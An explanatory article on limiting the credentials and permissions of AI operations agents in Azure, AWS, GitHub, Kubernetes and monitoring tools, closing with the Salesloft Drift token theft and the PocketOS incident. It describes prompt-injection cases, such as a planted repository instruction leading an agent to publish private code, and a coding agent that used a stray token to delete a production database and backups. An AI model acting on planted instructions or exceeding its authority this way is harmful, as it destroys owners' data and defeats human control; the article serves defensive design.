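The shop could limit the damage by giving checkout its own subscription. Removing the role would be simpler, but according to Microsoft's June 2026 documentation, customers can remove only entire resource groups, not individual permissions. On the same page, Microsoft tells customers to adjust permissions in Azure's access settings, where an owner can normally delete a single role assignment. The restriction may therefore apply only to the agent's own portal, and whether it was still in place in late 2026 is unclear. An administrator could delete the assignment on a test agent and check whether Azure accepts the change and whether the role comes back.

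The Reader role lets the agent see the database's connection limit but not the order records, because Azure separates permission to manage a resource from permission to read its contents. The agent can still see a password that a developer has typed into a container's ordinary environment variables, as with Lambda on AWS. The Log Analytics Reader role lets it read checkout's logs, including the delivery addresses. If all teams send their logs to one shared store, adding that store's resource group to the agent exposes every team's logs.

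An agent without write access can still investigate well if it receives the evidence. In one of the posts collected under Microsoft's *azure sre agent*, a Microsoft employee describes a customer with a web server on a virtual machine. The agent found causes quickly when it had the server's logs, disk metrics and configuration changes, and could do less when any of these were missing. The post gives no measurements. The employee recommends installing software that sends this evidence to Azure's log store, so that the agent never runs a command on the server. This also lets the organization decide in advance which data leaves the server, and remove secrets before it does.

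### Borrowing an administrator's permissions

At 14:20 the agent proposes the rollback, and an engineer tells it to go ahead. The agent tries the command under its managed identity, but Azure refuses because that identity can't change checkout. The agent then displays a "Grant permissions" button, which only works for someone with the SRE Agent Administrator role and a work or school account. If an administrator clicks it, the agent runs the command again with that person's credentials. Microsoft says the result names the person whose permissions the agent used, and the command still fails if that person lacks the necessary role in Azure.

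Azure SRE Agent can use a person's permissions for more than one operation. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* says the agent returns to its own identity once the operation is complete. *Agent Permissions* adds that Azure encrypts the person's token and stores it with the approval, and that in a deep investigation the agent reuses the token for all operations in that task. An administrator who approves one restart may therefore be lending the agent their permissions for the rest of the investigation, including for anything it attempts after reading a planted instruction.

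The token also appears to cover more than the approved command. The agent's request displays a scope, which in Microsoft's example is management.azure.com, the address of Azure's general management interface. That scope doesn't exclude deleting the order database if the administrator has permission to delete it. The shop therefore depends on the agent's software to run only what the administrator approved. AWS, by contrast, issues credentials only for the approved operation.

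Let A be the permissions of the managed identity and U those of the administrator. During the loan, the agent's permissions can extend to

E = A ∪ U

AWS's limits intersect with a role's permissions, so they can only reduce them, whereas lending the agent a person's permissions can only add to them. The shop can keep U small because the right to approve is separate from permissions in Azure. For example, the night shift lead could be an SRE Agent Administrator who is allowed to update checkout but not to change the database.

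### Who can approve, and what happens at night

Two further checks apply to the agent's actions. A user role determines what a person may do with the agent, and a run mode determines whether the agent waits for approval.

Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions* lists four roles. Readers can view investigations, and Standard Users can also question the agent and request actions. Authors can write custom agents and response plans, which set out how to handle a type of incident. Only Administrators can approve actions. As recently as May 2026, Microsoft listed only the other three roles, without Author. The agent's portal offers to make people Administrators if they hold Azure's general Owner or Contributor role on the agent but have no role in it yet, so the shop should count them as possible approvers.

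In Review mode, the agent proposes an action and waits. In Autonomous mode, it acts immediately and reports what it did. As Microsoft's *Run Modes* explains, permissions and run mode must both allow an action. If checkout fails at 3 a.m. and the agent wants to restart it, the outcome depends on the combination:

| Permission level | Review mode | Autonomous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Waits for an administrator to lend permissions | Waits for an administrator to lend permissions |
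| Privileged | Waits for an administrator's approval | Restarts checkout immediately |

*Agent Permissions* doesn't specify what happens if nobody answers, so the shop should make sure the request wakes somebody. Microsoft suggests the Standard User role for first responders, but at this shop that person would have to be an Administrator. The Privileged level with Autonomous mode avoids the wait, but the agent could then change production based on a wrong diagnosis before anyone has read the diagnosis.

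Neither check does much to limit reading. Microsoft says the agent runs read commands immediately, without approval. It uses its own identity, whoever asked the question. In *How to Connect Azure SRE Agent to Azure MCP*, dbandaru (2026) warns that people with access to the agent effectively inherit its identity's permissions. The warning concerns agents connected to Azure's MCP server, but the reasoning also applies to ordinary read commands. A warehouse trainee with the Standard User role and no access to checkout's logs could ask the agent for the latest failed orders and receive the customers' addresses. dbandaru suggests giving each group of users a separate agent with its own identity, which would prevent this.

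### Rules for individual tools

dchelupati, in *Microsoft announces Azure SRE Agent enterprise features at Build 2026*, lists a "granular permissions model" among five new features that Microsoft presented at its developer conference. Microsoft had already used similar words in 2025 for read-only access with approved writes. The 2026 model is probably the set of rules in Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies*, which allow a tool, block it or require approval for it. A rule can also match particular commands. For example, an administrator could block `RunKubectlWriteCommand(kubectl delete *)` to stop the agent from deleting objects in the cluster with that tool. These rules don't remove any permission from the managed identity, so they don't contradict the June statement.

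Administrators can block tools, but any user can allow a tool within a single conversation, which skips the approval even in Review mode. Microsoft's description implies that an engineer who isn't allowed to approve a change could bypass the approval by allowing the tool, unless an administrator had blocked it. Azure would still refuse the change at the Reader level, but it could go through at the Privileged level.

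The rules also depend on which tool the agent uses. A pattern that blocks delete commands in the shell doesn't cover Python scripts, so the administrator needs a separate rule for those. In another of Microsoft's posts, the agent reads cloud costs through its tool for write commands, because the query uses a type of web request that usually changes something. Blocking that tool would therefore also block the cost query, even though it only reads data.

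User roles have a similar gap, since an Author can't connect a code repository through the portal but can through Azure's management interface. Azure's check of the managed identity is the firmer limit because it applies whichever tool the agent uses to send the request.

### A flaw in authorization

All of these checks depend on Microsoft's service applying them correctly. In August 2026, Microsoft disclosed a flaw in the agent, CVE-2026-62830. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-62830* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes the flaw in one sentence, as missing authorization that lets an attacker who already has some access gain more privileges over a network. Its severity score is 9.9 out of 10.

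Lutra Security's *Azure SRE Agent Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026) reproduces the metrics behind that score. The attacker needs only low privileges and no help from another person, and the damage can extend beyond the component that contains the flaw. The record also lists an official fix and no known working exploit.

Callahan (2026), in *CVSS 9.9 Flaw in Azure SRE Agent Breaks OBO Flow*, claims that the flaw broke the on-behalf-of flow through which the agent borrows a person's permissions. This is unconfirmed, because Microsoft's description doesn't mention that flow and the missing check could just as well have concerned user roles. Callahan also writes that customers have no patch to install, which is compatible with an official fix because Microsoft runs the service and can repair it there. An earlier flaw, CVE-2026-32173, let outsiders obtain information from the agent,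 according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-29903 · Microsoft · Azure Sre Agent* (2026).

### How one token can name a person and an agent

Borrowing permissions is a form of delegated access. The engineer could simply give the agent their password, but the agent could then do everything the engineer can do, for as long as the password worked. An on-behalf-of exchange avoids this:

1. The engineer signs in to the agent's service, which receives a token meant for that service alone.
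2. The service sends the token to the identity provider, proves its own identity and asks for a token for another system, such as the log platform.
3. The identity provider checks that the service may do this and issues a new short-lived token.
4. The log platform receives the new token and applies the engineer's permissions.

OAuth is a widely used standard for giving software limited access without sharing a password. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, published OAuth's general method for this exchange as RFC 8693 in 2020. The service sends a "subject token" for the person and can add an "actor token" for itself. Microsoft's exchange uses the same idea but an older form of request.

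RFC 8693 distinguishes two results. With impersonation, the new token names only the engineer, and the log platform can't tell that an agent sent the request. With delegation, the token also contains an "act" claim, a field that names the party acting for the engineer. If an engineer called Maria asked the shop's agent to read checkout's logs, the main fields could be:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
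  "aud": "https://logs.shop.example",
  "sub": "maria",
  "act": { "sub": "checkout-agent" },
  "scope": "logs.read"
}
```

"iss" is the identity provider that issued the token, and "aud" is the system that should accept it. "sub" is the person whose permissions apply, and "act" is the agent using them. The scope restricts the token to reading logs, even if Maria can also delete them. If the agent passed the task to a second agent, the new token could name both agents, one nested inside the other. The log platform would decide whether to allow access based on Maria and the second agent; the first agent would be listed only for information.

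The "act" claim helps an audit only if the log platform copies it into its source log instead of writing just "maria".

Standards specifically for AI agents are less advanced. Proposals at the IETF have circulated as Internet-Drafts, working documents that expire after six months unless somebody renews them. Under a 2025 draft, the person would consent to a particular agent, and the "act" claim would name that agent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on agent identity and authorization in February 2026 and invited comments until 2 April. The paper proposed a project to demonstrate how existing standards could be applied to agents, and set no requirements. The shop can already ask whether a product issues tokens with an "act" claim and whether its sources log that claim, but neither document is a finished agent standard that the shop can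 require a vendor to meet.

### Choosing between the agent's identity and the person's

| | Agent's own identity | Delegated access |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The same for every user, including people with less access | Depends on the person, and can be very broad for an administrator |
| Accountability | The source log names the agent; only the agent journal may show who asked | The source log names the person, and the agent only if the token and log include it |
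| Unattended work | Possible at any hour | Needs a person to approve, or a token stored beforehand |

The agent's own identity suits investigations that start from an alert. At 14:07 nobody has asked the agent a question, so there is no person whose permissions it could sensibly use. The shop can also review the agent's one fixed set of permissions and withdraw it without locking out an engineer.

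Delegated access suits questions from individual people, because it stops them from using the agent to see more than they otherwise could. At its 2026 Ignite conference, Microsoft introduced debugging sessions in Azure Container Apps in which the agent uses the developer's identity. The agent asks before it reads anything and can't change resources. The developer's credentials stay in the browser, and Azure deletes the agent's isolated workspace afterwards. The only record of the session is a transcript that the developer can download. If the developer doesn't download it, the organization has no agent journal and must rely on source logs that may show only the developer's name.

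The two approaches can also be combined. For a question from the warehouse trainee, a source could permit only what both the agent and the trainee may read, A ∩ U, where U is now the trainee's permissions. The agent then couldn't read Checkout's addresses for the trainee. A token that names both the agent and the trainee gives the source the information it needs for this check. When Azure SRE Agent borrows the administrator's permissions, it instead adds them to its own.

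### An agent identity in Teams, and access to other clouds

Also at Ignite, Microsoft announced that the agent can join Teams as a member with its own Entra agent identity, a type of directory entry for AI agents. This should let colleagues and auditors distinguish the agent's messages from those of the engineer who connected it. But the agent's new connections to AWS and Google Cloud, released as a public preview, still use a managed identity.

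These connections use federation, in which one cloud accepts an identity that another has verified. The agent proves its managed identity to AWS, takes on a role there and receives temporary credentials, so the shop doesn't need to store an AWS key in Azure. Google Cloud has an equivalent exchange. Each cloud still sets the agent's permissions there, so if an administrator switches a Google connection from "Read" to "Write", the agent gains no permission that Google hasn't already granted.

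Each AWS account needs its own connection and role, while one Google connection can cover several projects, which are Google's units for separating systems. The settings for AWS tools and approvals apply to all AWS connections. If the shop let the agent use a tool without approval in its test account, the agent could also use it without approval in production, unless the production role blocked it.

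In CloudTrail, the agent appears under the role "SREAgentRole", with a session name that starts with "AzureSREAgent-". The session name is the same for all of the agent's investigations, so an auditor would have to match a read's timestamp against the agent journal to find out which investigation caused it. In Google Cloud, the shop may first have to enable Data Access audit logs, because without them the logs could omit the agent's reads.

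## GitHub, Kubernetes and monitoring platforms: credentials outside the cloud account

The shop's code repository and a log platform that another company runs have their own accounts and issue their own credentials, so a role in AWS or Azure doesn't determine what the agent can read there. A Kubernetes cluster also has its own permissions, even when it runs inside the cloud account. An engineer who connects these sources in a hurry can easily give the agent a personal key that never expires, even if its cloud role is carefully limited.

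### Three kinds of GitHub token

Suppose the shop keeps its code and deployment records on GitHub. To find the function that never closes its database connection, the agent has to read only the checkout repository and its list of deployments.

A classic personal access token is the quickest credential to create. It acts as a key to one person's GitHub account, and with a broad scope such as "repo" it works in every repository that person can access. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) reports that a classic token with the "repo" scope gives an agent using GitHub's MCP server about 40 tools, 16 of which can write. The paper's example task, summarizing the open issues in one repository, needs two tools, both read-only. The shop's agent needs little more, but with this token it could also change the code that takes payments.

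Parkinson and colleagues also describe a reported attack in which an instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. They argue that a fine-grained token with read access to a single repository would have prevented this. The owner of such a token chooses its repositories and sets each permission separately, for example "Contents: read". The token can still read every public repository on GitHub, so the agent could have come across the planted instruction, but it could not have opened the private code or used the token to publish anything.

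Both types of personal token depend on a person's account. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, a token stops working when its owner loses access to the resource. If the engineer who created the agent's token left the shop, the agent would lose access to the repository, and the shop might not notice until the next outage. For long-lived integrations, GitHub recommends a GitHub App, a software identity that an organization can register and install on chosen repositories. Its installation tokens belong to the installation rather than to a person's account, and they expire after an hour.

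| | Classic personal token | Fine-grained personal token | App installation token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repositories | All that the person can access | Chosen ones from one owner, plus public ones | All or some of those in the installation |
| Permissions | Broad scopes | Set one by one | Set one by one |
| Lifetime | Long, unless the owner sets an expiry date | Up to a year, or no expiry | One hour |
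| Name in the log | The person | The person | The App |
| How the organization stops it | Blocks classic tokens in general | Revokes the single token | Uninstalls the App |

To get an installation token, a program signs a short statement with the App's private key and sends it to GitHub. The request can ask for less than the installation allows:

```json
{
  "repositories": ["checkout"],
  "permissions": {
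    "contents": "read",
    "deployments": "read"
  }
}
```

GitHub never issues a token with more access than the installation has, but the token gets all of that access if the program omits these fields. The shop could install one App on ten repositories and request a token for only the repository that the alert concerns. This protects the other nine from a misled agent only if the agent can't read the App's private key, because anyone with the key can request a token for all ten. A separate program should hold the key and give the agent the token.

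An installation token's one-hour lifetime is longer than many investigations take. The program can revoke the token when the investigation ends, and Parkinson and colleagues note that any limit shorter than an hour requires either revocation or a proxy between the agent and GitHub. In April 2026, GitHub began to introduce a longer format for installation tokens, so log searches for leaked tokens could miss them if the search pattern matches exactly 40 characters.

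The shop's emergency plan also needs a separate step for Apps. After a serious breach, some large GitHub customers can delete all their users' tokens and keys at once, but GitHub warns that repairing the broken automations could take months. The deletion also doesn't affect the installation tokens that Apps use, so it wouldn't cut off the agent. Uninstalling the App deactivates all its tokens without affecting the engineers' own access.

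### What GitHub records

If the agent uses an engineer's personal token, GitHub's audit log records its actions under the engineer's name. The same happens when a GitHub App acts on behalf of a user. The log shows the App's own name only when the App uses an installation token.

GitHub's *About token data in the audit log for an enterprise* explains that the audit log entry for an action outside the website also contains the type of credential, its scopes where it has any, and a hash of the token. A hash is a value that anyone with the token can calculate but that can't practically be turned back into the token. If a token leaks, an administrator can calculate its hash and find every logged action that used the token.

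This works well for one token that lasts a year. An agent with hourly tokens may use many in a day, and the tokens may no longer exist by the time somebody has a question. The program that requests them should therefore save each token's hash with the investigation number.

The log may not contain the read. GitHub made API requests, which are requests sent by software, available in its enterprise log stream in January 2025 (*Audit log streaming of API requests is generally available*, 2025). An administrator has to turn this on, and GitHub leaves out requests to public repositories. GitHub records clones, which are complete copies of a repository, as Git events. It keeps Git events for seven days, compared with up to six months for most other events (*Access, capture, and consume your audit logs*). If the shop asked two weeks after the incident whether the agent had cloned another team's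 repository, it could answer from GitHub's records only if it had exported them.

### Azure SRE Agent with the shop's own App

Azure SRE Agent's quickest connection to GitHub uses a person's sign-in. Microsoft's *Bring Your Own GitHub App* announces an alternative for organizations that want a service identity. The shop registers an App with read-only permission for repository contents and metadata, installs it on the checkout repository, and stores the App's private key in Key Vault, Azure's store for keys and passwords. The agent then obtains hourly installation tokens, and GitHub attributes its requests to the App. Microsoft's *Connect GitHub Enterprise Cloud* labels the feature a preview.

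Microsoft has published two sets of instructions that protect the private key differently. In *Set Up GitHub BYO App Connector*, the agent uses its managed identity to have Key Vault sign the statement for GitHub, and the key never leaves the vault. In *Set up GitHub BYO App connector in Azure SRE Agent*, which is probably older, the shop stores the key as an ordinary secret that the agent reads using its identity.

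The signing method is safer because a thief who took over the agent's identity could request signatures only while they kept that access. If the key is readable, the thief could copy it and request tokens from anywhere until the shop replaced it. The address in the settings shows which method the shop uses, with "/keys/" for signing and "/secrets/" for a readable key. The permission to sign should cover only this key, since a permission for the whole vault lets the agent use the other keys in it.

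Once connected, the agent clones the repositories into its own workspace and updates the copies every 30 minutes, according to Microsoft's *GitHub Connector*. GitHub can record that the App fetched checkout at 13:50, but only the agent journal could show that the agent opened a particular file in its copy at 14:10. At 14:07 the copy might predate the code released at 13:58, so the agent should compare the copy's latest commit with the one in the deployment history.

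Using a GitHub App doesn't remove personal tokens from every connection. Microsoft also offers a connection to GitHub's MCP server, which has more tools and its own approval rules, but this connection requires a personal access token. A team that adds it would again have an agent acting under an engineer's name. The team can skip this connection if the agent only reads code, or use a short-lived, fine-grained token.

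### A service account for the cluster

In the checkout incident, the agent reads the cluster to confirm that every copy of checkout runs the new version. An agent that the shop built itself could do so with this role:

```yaml
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: Role
metadata:
  namespace: checkout
  name: incident-reader
rules:
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["pods", "events"]
  verbs: ["get", "list", "watch"]
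- apiGroups: ["apps"]
  resources: ["deployments", "replicasets"]
  verbs: ["get", "list", "watch"]
```

The first rule covers checkout's pods and events, such as restarts. The second covers the objects that specify which version should run and how many copies. The role deliberately gives no access to pod logs. Kubernetes treats these as a separate resource, "pods/log", that a role has to name, according to the copy of its documentation at CNCFStack. The agent already gets checkout's logs from the log platform, and reading them in the cluster would bypass any masking that the shop applies before they reach that platform.

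An administrator then binds the role to a service account. *Kubernetes Authorization (RBAC)*, a tutorial, uses the account named "default" to keep the exercise simple. In production this would be a mistake, because every pod in the namespace that doesn't specify another account runs as "default". All those programs would receive the agent's permissions, and the cluster's log couldn't distinguish their requests from the agent's. The shop should create an account for the agent alone, for example "incident-agent", and request a token for it when an investigation starts:

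```
kubectl create token incident-agent --namespace checkout --duration 15m
```

The token normally expires after 15 minutes, although a cluster can be configured to issue tokens with a different lifetime. Before version 1.24, released in 2022, Kubernetes by default created a permanent token for every service account and stored it in the cluster. Clusters that began on those earlier versions may still contain such tokens, and administrators can still create them. Kubernetes has no command to revoke a single short-lived token. Deleting the service account invalidates all its tokens, which is another reason not to share the account with other programs.

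### What the view roles show and withhold

Writing a custom role takes time, so many administrators will use Kubernetes's built-in "view" role. It excludes Secrets but includes read access to pod logs and ConfigMaps (objects that store ordinary settings), either of which may contain a password.

AWS's managed Kubernetes service, EKS, has its own versions of such roles. AWS DevOps Agent reaches an EKS cluster with its AWS role, so it needs no service account. Instead, an administrator registers the AWS role in the cluster and attaches an access policy, either for the whole cluster or for chosen namespaces. AWS's *Review access policy permissions* describes the available policies. Two of them have similar names but very different contents:

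| | Secrets | ConfigMaps | Pod logs | Variables typed into a pod's definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's "incident-reader" | No | No | No | Yes |
| Kubernetes "view" | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AmazonEKSViewPolicy | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AmazonEKSAdminViewPolicy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last policy doesn't allow changes, but it lets the agent read every Secret in its scope. The last column applies even to the shop's narrow role, because the agent has to read a pod's definition to check its version. If developers refer to a Secret in the definition instead of writing the password there, the agent sees only the Secret's name.

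A role that allows only "list" on Secrets isn't safe either, because the response includes the secrets' values as well as their names. Datadog's configuration rule *Service account allows access secrets* therefore flags any service account that has "get", "list" or "watch" on Secrets.

Like AWS's managed policy for its agent, the "view" role can grow after an administrator assigns it. Software that the shop installs in the cluster can extend the role to cover new types of object, some of which may hold connection details. A role that the shop writes itself doesn't change in this way.

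### How finely a monitoring token can be limited

Log and metrics platforms differ more than repositories do in how narrowly they can restrict a token. Splunk, a log platform, gives an authentication token the permissions of the user it belongs to. That user's roles determine which indexes, or separate stores of log entries, they can search. A role can also add a filter to every search and limit the period that a search covers. The shop could send checkout's logs to their own index and create a user for the agent with this role:

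```ini
[role_checkout_agent]
search = enabled
srchIndexesAllowed = checkout
srchTimeWin = 7200
```

The last line limits each search to a two-hour time range, which Splunk counts in seconds. The role should not inherit from Splunk's standard "user" role, which can search all ordinary indexes by default. Splunk adds inherited indexes to a role's own, so if the role inherited from "user", the line that names checkout would not restrict its searches.

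The access controls available in Grafana, which displays metrics and logs from many systems, can depend on the edition. In Grafana Cloud, the hosted version, an access policy can let a token read only logs with particular labels, such as `{service="checkout"}`. The token can also have an expiry date. If someone mistakenly gave warehouse logs the checkout label, an agent restricted to checkout logs could read them too.

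The free, self-hosted version of Grafana controls access much more coarsely. A service account with the lowest ordinary role, Viewer, can send any query to any data source in its Grafana organization, including queries that aren't on any dashboard. If the shop's sales team had connected the order database to draw a revenue chart, an agent with a Viewer token could query the orders through Grafana, even though the shop had denied it access to the database in AWS and Kubernetes. The shop could move the sales team's data source to a separate Grafana organization. It should also give Grafana a database account that can read only daily totals, which would protect the orders from people with Viewer access too.

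Indexes, filters and labels include or exclude whole log entries, so the delivery addresses in checkout's error lines still need masking.

### A proxy for a list of queries

When a platform offers only broad access, the shop can put a small program, a proxy, between the platform and the agent. The proxy holds the platform's token, and the agent has a credential that works only with the proxy. Instead of writing queries, the agent selects one from a list:

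| Query | What the proxy fixes | What the agent chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Checkout only, one value a minute | Start and end, at most two hours apart |
| Database connections | The order database's connection count | Start and end, at most two hours apart |
| Error lines | Checkout only, at most 200 lines, no delivery notes | Start and end, and one of five error types |

At 14:08 the agent asks for the error rate from 13:50 to 14:08. The proxy checks that both values are times less than two hours apart, inserts them into a prewritten query, and sends it with the platform's token. It then records the query, the agent's identity and the investigation. This record is essential because the platform's log identifies only the proxy as the sender.

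If the proxy pastes a free-text search term from the agent directly into the query, an agent that has read a planted instruction could add a condition that returns another team's logs. The proxy therefore has to treat everything the agent sends as a value, as parameterised queries do. The agent must also have no way to reach the platform except through the proxy.

A list of approved queries can't cover every fault. If checkout had failed because a payment provider's certificate expired, none of these three queries would show it. The agent would have to report that it lacked the evidence, and an engineer would run the necessary query by hand and perhaps add it to the list. If a platform can restrict access by index or label, the shop is probably better off with a narrow token, which lets the agent run queries nobody anticipated on the data it is allowed to see. The proxy makes more sense for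 a few numbers from a very sensitive source, such as the count of unfinished orders.

Some companies sell gateways that control which tools an agent can use. SecureAuth's *GitHub* describes one that applies a rule to each tool of GitHub's MCP server and records every call, so an administrator can let an agent read pull requests (proposed code changes) but not merge them. Such rules are coarser than a list of allowed queries, because an agent that may use the code search tool can generally search every repository that the tool's credential can read.

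### MCP tokens for one server

An MCP server gives the agent tools, such as log search, and carries out the calls on the platform behind it. The agent's connection to the server and the server's connection to the platform each need their own credential.

MCP's authorization rules build on OAuth and cover the first connection. The agent's software requests a token and names the server that will receive it. The identity provider issues the token for that server, and the server must reject any token issued for another. These requirements date from the MCP specification's June 2025 revision. Suppose the shop's agent used one server for logs and another for deployments. If an intruder took over the deployment server, the log server would reject the tokens collected there.

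The specification also forbids a server from passing the agent's token on to the platform. If the log server did this and the log platform accepted the token, the agent could send the same token straight to the platform and bypass the server's checks, including its list of permitted queries. An intruder on the server could use each token the server received to search the platform. The platform's log would also record the agent as the sender of requests the server had made. The server must therefore get a separate token for the platform, for example through the on-behalf-of exchange Azure SRE Agent uses.

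These rules don't limit the second credential's permissions. The agent might present a narrow token, valid for ten minutes, to a tool server that holds a permanent administrator key for the log platform. Parkinson and colleagues count tool servers among the components that an attacker may control, because a server can use the full scope of its credentials. The shop has to check the credential behind each server as carefully as the agent's own.

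The specification also makes authorization optional, and its OAuth rules don't apply to a server that runs on the agent's machine. Such a server normally reads its credentials from environment variables, where an agent that can run commands may also find them. AWS lets customers connect remote MCP servers with either OAuth or API keys. An API key has no built-in link to a particular server, so the shop should create a separate key for each server.

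AWS's *AmazonEKSMCPReadOnlyAccess* policy allows only read-only tools in the EKS MCP service and keeps the agent from changing the cluster through that service. Read-only tools could still expose Secrets and other teams' namespaces, so the permissions inside the cluster have to block access to them.

### One registration for several Agent Spaces

AWS DevOps Agent has a separate role in each cloud account, but an administrator registers many outside tools only once, for the AWS account that hosts the Agent Spaces. All the Agent Spaces in that account share the registration. AWS lists GitHub, GitLab, Datadog, New Relic, Splunk and remote MCP servers among these tools. Each Agent Space then has its own selection of resources, such as particular repositories.

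Suppose the shop has one Agent Space for checkout and another for the warehouse in its operations account, and both use Splunk. The registration holds a single bearer token, which works for anyone who presents it. Let C be everything that this token can read, and let S₁ and S₂ be the data that the two Agent Spaces need. The token has to cover both:

S₁ ∪ S₂ ⊆ C

Both agents send Splunk the same token, so Splunk can't refuse the warehouse's agent access to checkout's logs. The only remaining separation is AWS's check that each Agent Space uses only what it has selected. AWS describes the isolation between Agent Spaces as strict, and there is no public evidence that the check fails. But the check applies only inside AWS's service, so anyone who steals the token can get everything it gives access to.

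It's also unclear how precise the selection is. A repository is an obvious unit to select, but for Splunk, AWS mentions only "specific Splunk data sources" and doesn't say whether selecting them restricts the searches an agent can run. The shop can find out by asking the warehouse's agent to retrieve a harmless test entry from checkout's index.

The shared token also has the same drawbacks as the shop's shared administrator key. Revoking it stops both agents, and Splunk's log records both under the same user.

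Filtering by network address doesn't fully protect against a stolen token. AWS publishes the addresses the agent connects from in each Region, so that customers can allow them through a firewall. The lists aren't specific to a customer, so different customers' agents presumably share the addresses. The firewall would stop a thief who used the token from a laptop, but probably not one who registered it in their own Agent Space.

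The registration applies only within its AWS account, so the shop could move the warehouse's Agent Space to a different account and register Splunk there with another user, whose role can search only the warehouse's index. Splunk would then enforce the separation itself, and an engineer could revoke either token without affecting the other. For GitHub, an administrator should check that the second registration has its own list of repositories, because two AWS accounts might connect through the same App installation.

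An additional account for every team would be a lot of work, and teams whose engineers already read each other's logs would gain little from it. A separate account with its own token is worth the trouble for payroll, because if payroll's Agent Space shares a registration with checkout's, the protection of the shop's most sensitive logs depends on a selection in AWS's settings.

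## Two failures of stored credentials: Salesloft Drift in 2025 and PocketOS in 2026

When a company connects Splunk to AWS DevOps Agent, AWS stores the Splunk token, and the company relies on AWS to keep it safe. Customers of Drift, a chat agent that talks to visitors on company websites, relied on its owner Salesloft in the same way. In August 2025, thieves used tokens stolen from Drift to copy many of those customers' records. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, found a token in a file and used it to delete the company's production database. An agent that investigates outages needs the same sort of credentials, although neither of these agents was doing that work.

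### How the thieves reached Salesforce

Many companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep customer records and support cases, and Drift held the OAuth tokens for these connections. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, which reports the findings of the security firm Mandiant, attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025. They downloaded code, added a guest user and used personal access tokens to look for stored secrets. They then entered Drift's AWS environment and stole the customers' OAuth tokens.

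In September, CyberScoop reported that Salesloft had not explained how the thieves got into the GitHub account. According to Mandiant's final summary, the thieves also copied secrets from environment variables, which may have given them a way into AWS.

From 8 to 18 August, the thieves used the tokens to query customers' Salesforce data. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report from Google's threat intelligence group, describes how the thieves first counted the accounts, sales opportunities, users and cases, and then exported large volumes of records. Afterwards they searched the copies for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Long-term AWS keys have identifiers that start with "AKIA", so an ordinary text search finds them. Google's researchers think the main purpose of the theft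 was to collect credentials.

Support cases are a good place to look for keys because customers paste logs and settings into them. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, used Drift as a contact channel on its website. The attacker stole the text of its support cases and the contact details in them, but no attachments (Cloudflare, 2025). Cloudflare searched the stolen text, found 104 of its own API tokens and replaced them all. It saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

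Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. In September, The Hacker News counted 22 companies that had confirmed an impact. The real number is probably between the two, because some of the potentially affected organisations may have lost nothing and some affected ones may not have disclosed it. The damage also varied. HackerOne, which handles reports of security flaws, said the thieves saw some of its Salesforce records but no customer vulnerability data, according to *Companies affected by the widespread Salesloft Drift OAuth token compromise*, a list of company statements.

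On 9 August the thieves also used tokens for Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft had at first indicated that customers without a Salesforce connection were safe, but on 28 August Google advised all Drift customers to treat every token stored in the product as potentially compromised.

### What the logs still showed

Cloudflare could reconstruct most of what the thieves did in its Salesforce data, often to the second:

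| Time (UTC) | What the thieves did |
|---|---|
| 12 August, 22:14 | Logged in with the stolen credential and listed the types of data |
| 13 August, 19:33 | Looked up the structure of support cases and ran a first broad query |
| 14 August | Counted accounts, contacts and users, and checked the limits on requests |
| 16 August, 19:28 | Counted the cases |
| 17 August, 11:11:56 to 11:15:18 | Exported the text of the cases |
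| 17 August, 11:15:42 | Deleted the export job |

The thieves deleted the job, which removed the main evidence of the export, but Cloudflare reconstructed the sequence of events from other logs. Larsen and colleagues also report that the thieves deleted query jobs, but that this didn't affect the logs. An investigating agent's source logs need the same protection, so none of the agent's credentials should allow anyone to delete them.

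The thieves used Drift's own credential but connected from other IP addresses. Salesloft told customers that genuine Drift traffic came only from a published list of addresses and that they should treat any other successful connection as suspect. Investigators could use the list to separate the thieves' requests from Drift's. The logs could not show what the thieves did with the data afterwards, so Cloudflare had to treat everything in the stolen cases as compromised. Cloudflare began investigating only after Salesforce and Salesloft notified it on 23 August, six days after the export.

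### How PocketOS lost its database

Most of what is public about the PocketOS deletion comes from the company's founder, Jer Crane. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that on Friday 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running the model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for tests. The agent encountered a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database. It searched for a token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to send a single request to Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems. The volume belonged to production, and the request deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds.

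Crane then asked the agent why it had done this. It answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. The language model wrote this explanation, which Crane calls a confession, after the event, and nobody can check it against what actually led to the request. The command itself, which Crane published and Railway reproduced in its reply, is better evidence.

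### What the token allowed, and what came back

Crane says he created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses for PocketOS's services. He is the only source for this, but Railway hasn't disputed it. Both sides agree that the token could do far more. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the token had account scope, the broadest of four levels, which covers everything in every workspace the user belongs to.

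Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have chosen a narrower token. Crane claims that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists tokens for one workspace or one project, which an administrator can narrow to one environment. He also lists OAuth access with finer permissions for outside apps, but concedes that Railway's setup didn't make the choice obvious. A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion, but Crane presumably needed to manage domains in production. Abdelwahab doesn't describe any way to limit a project token to domain changes, so even the narrowest token suited to that job might have been able to delete the production volume.

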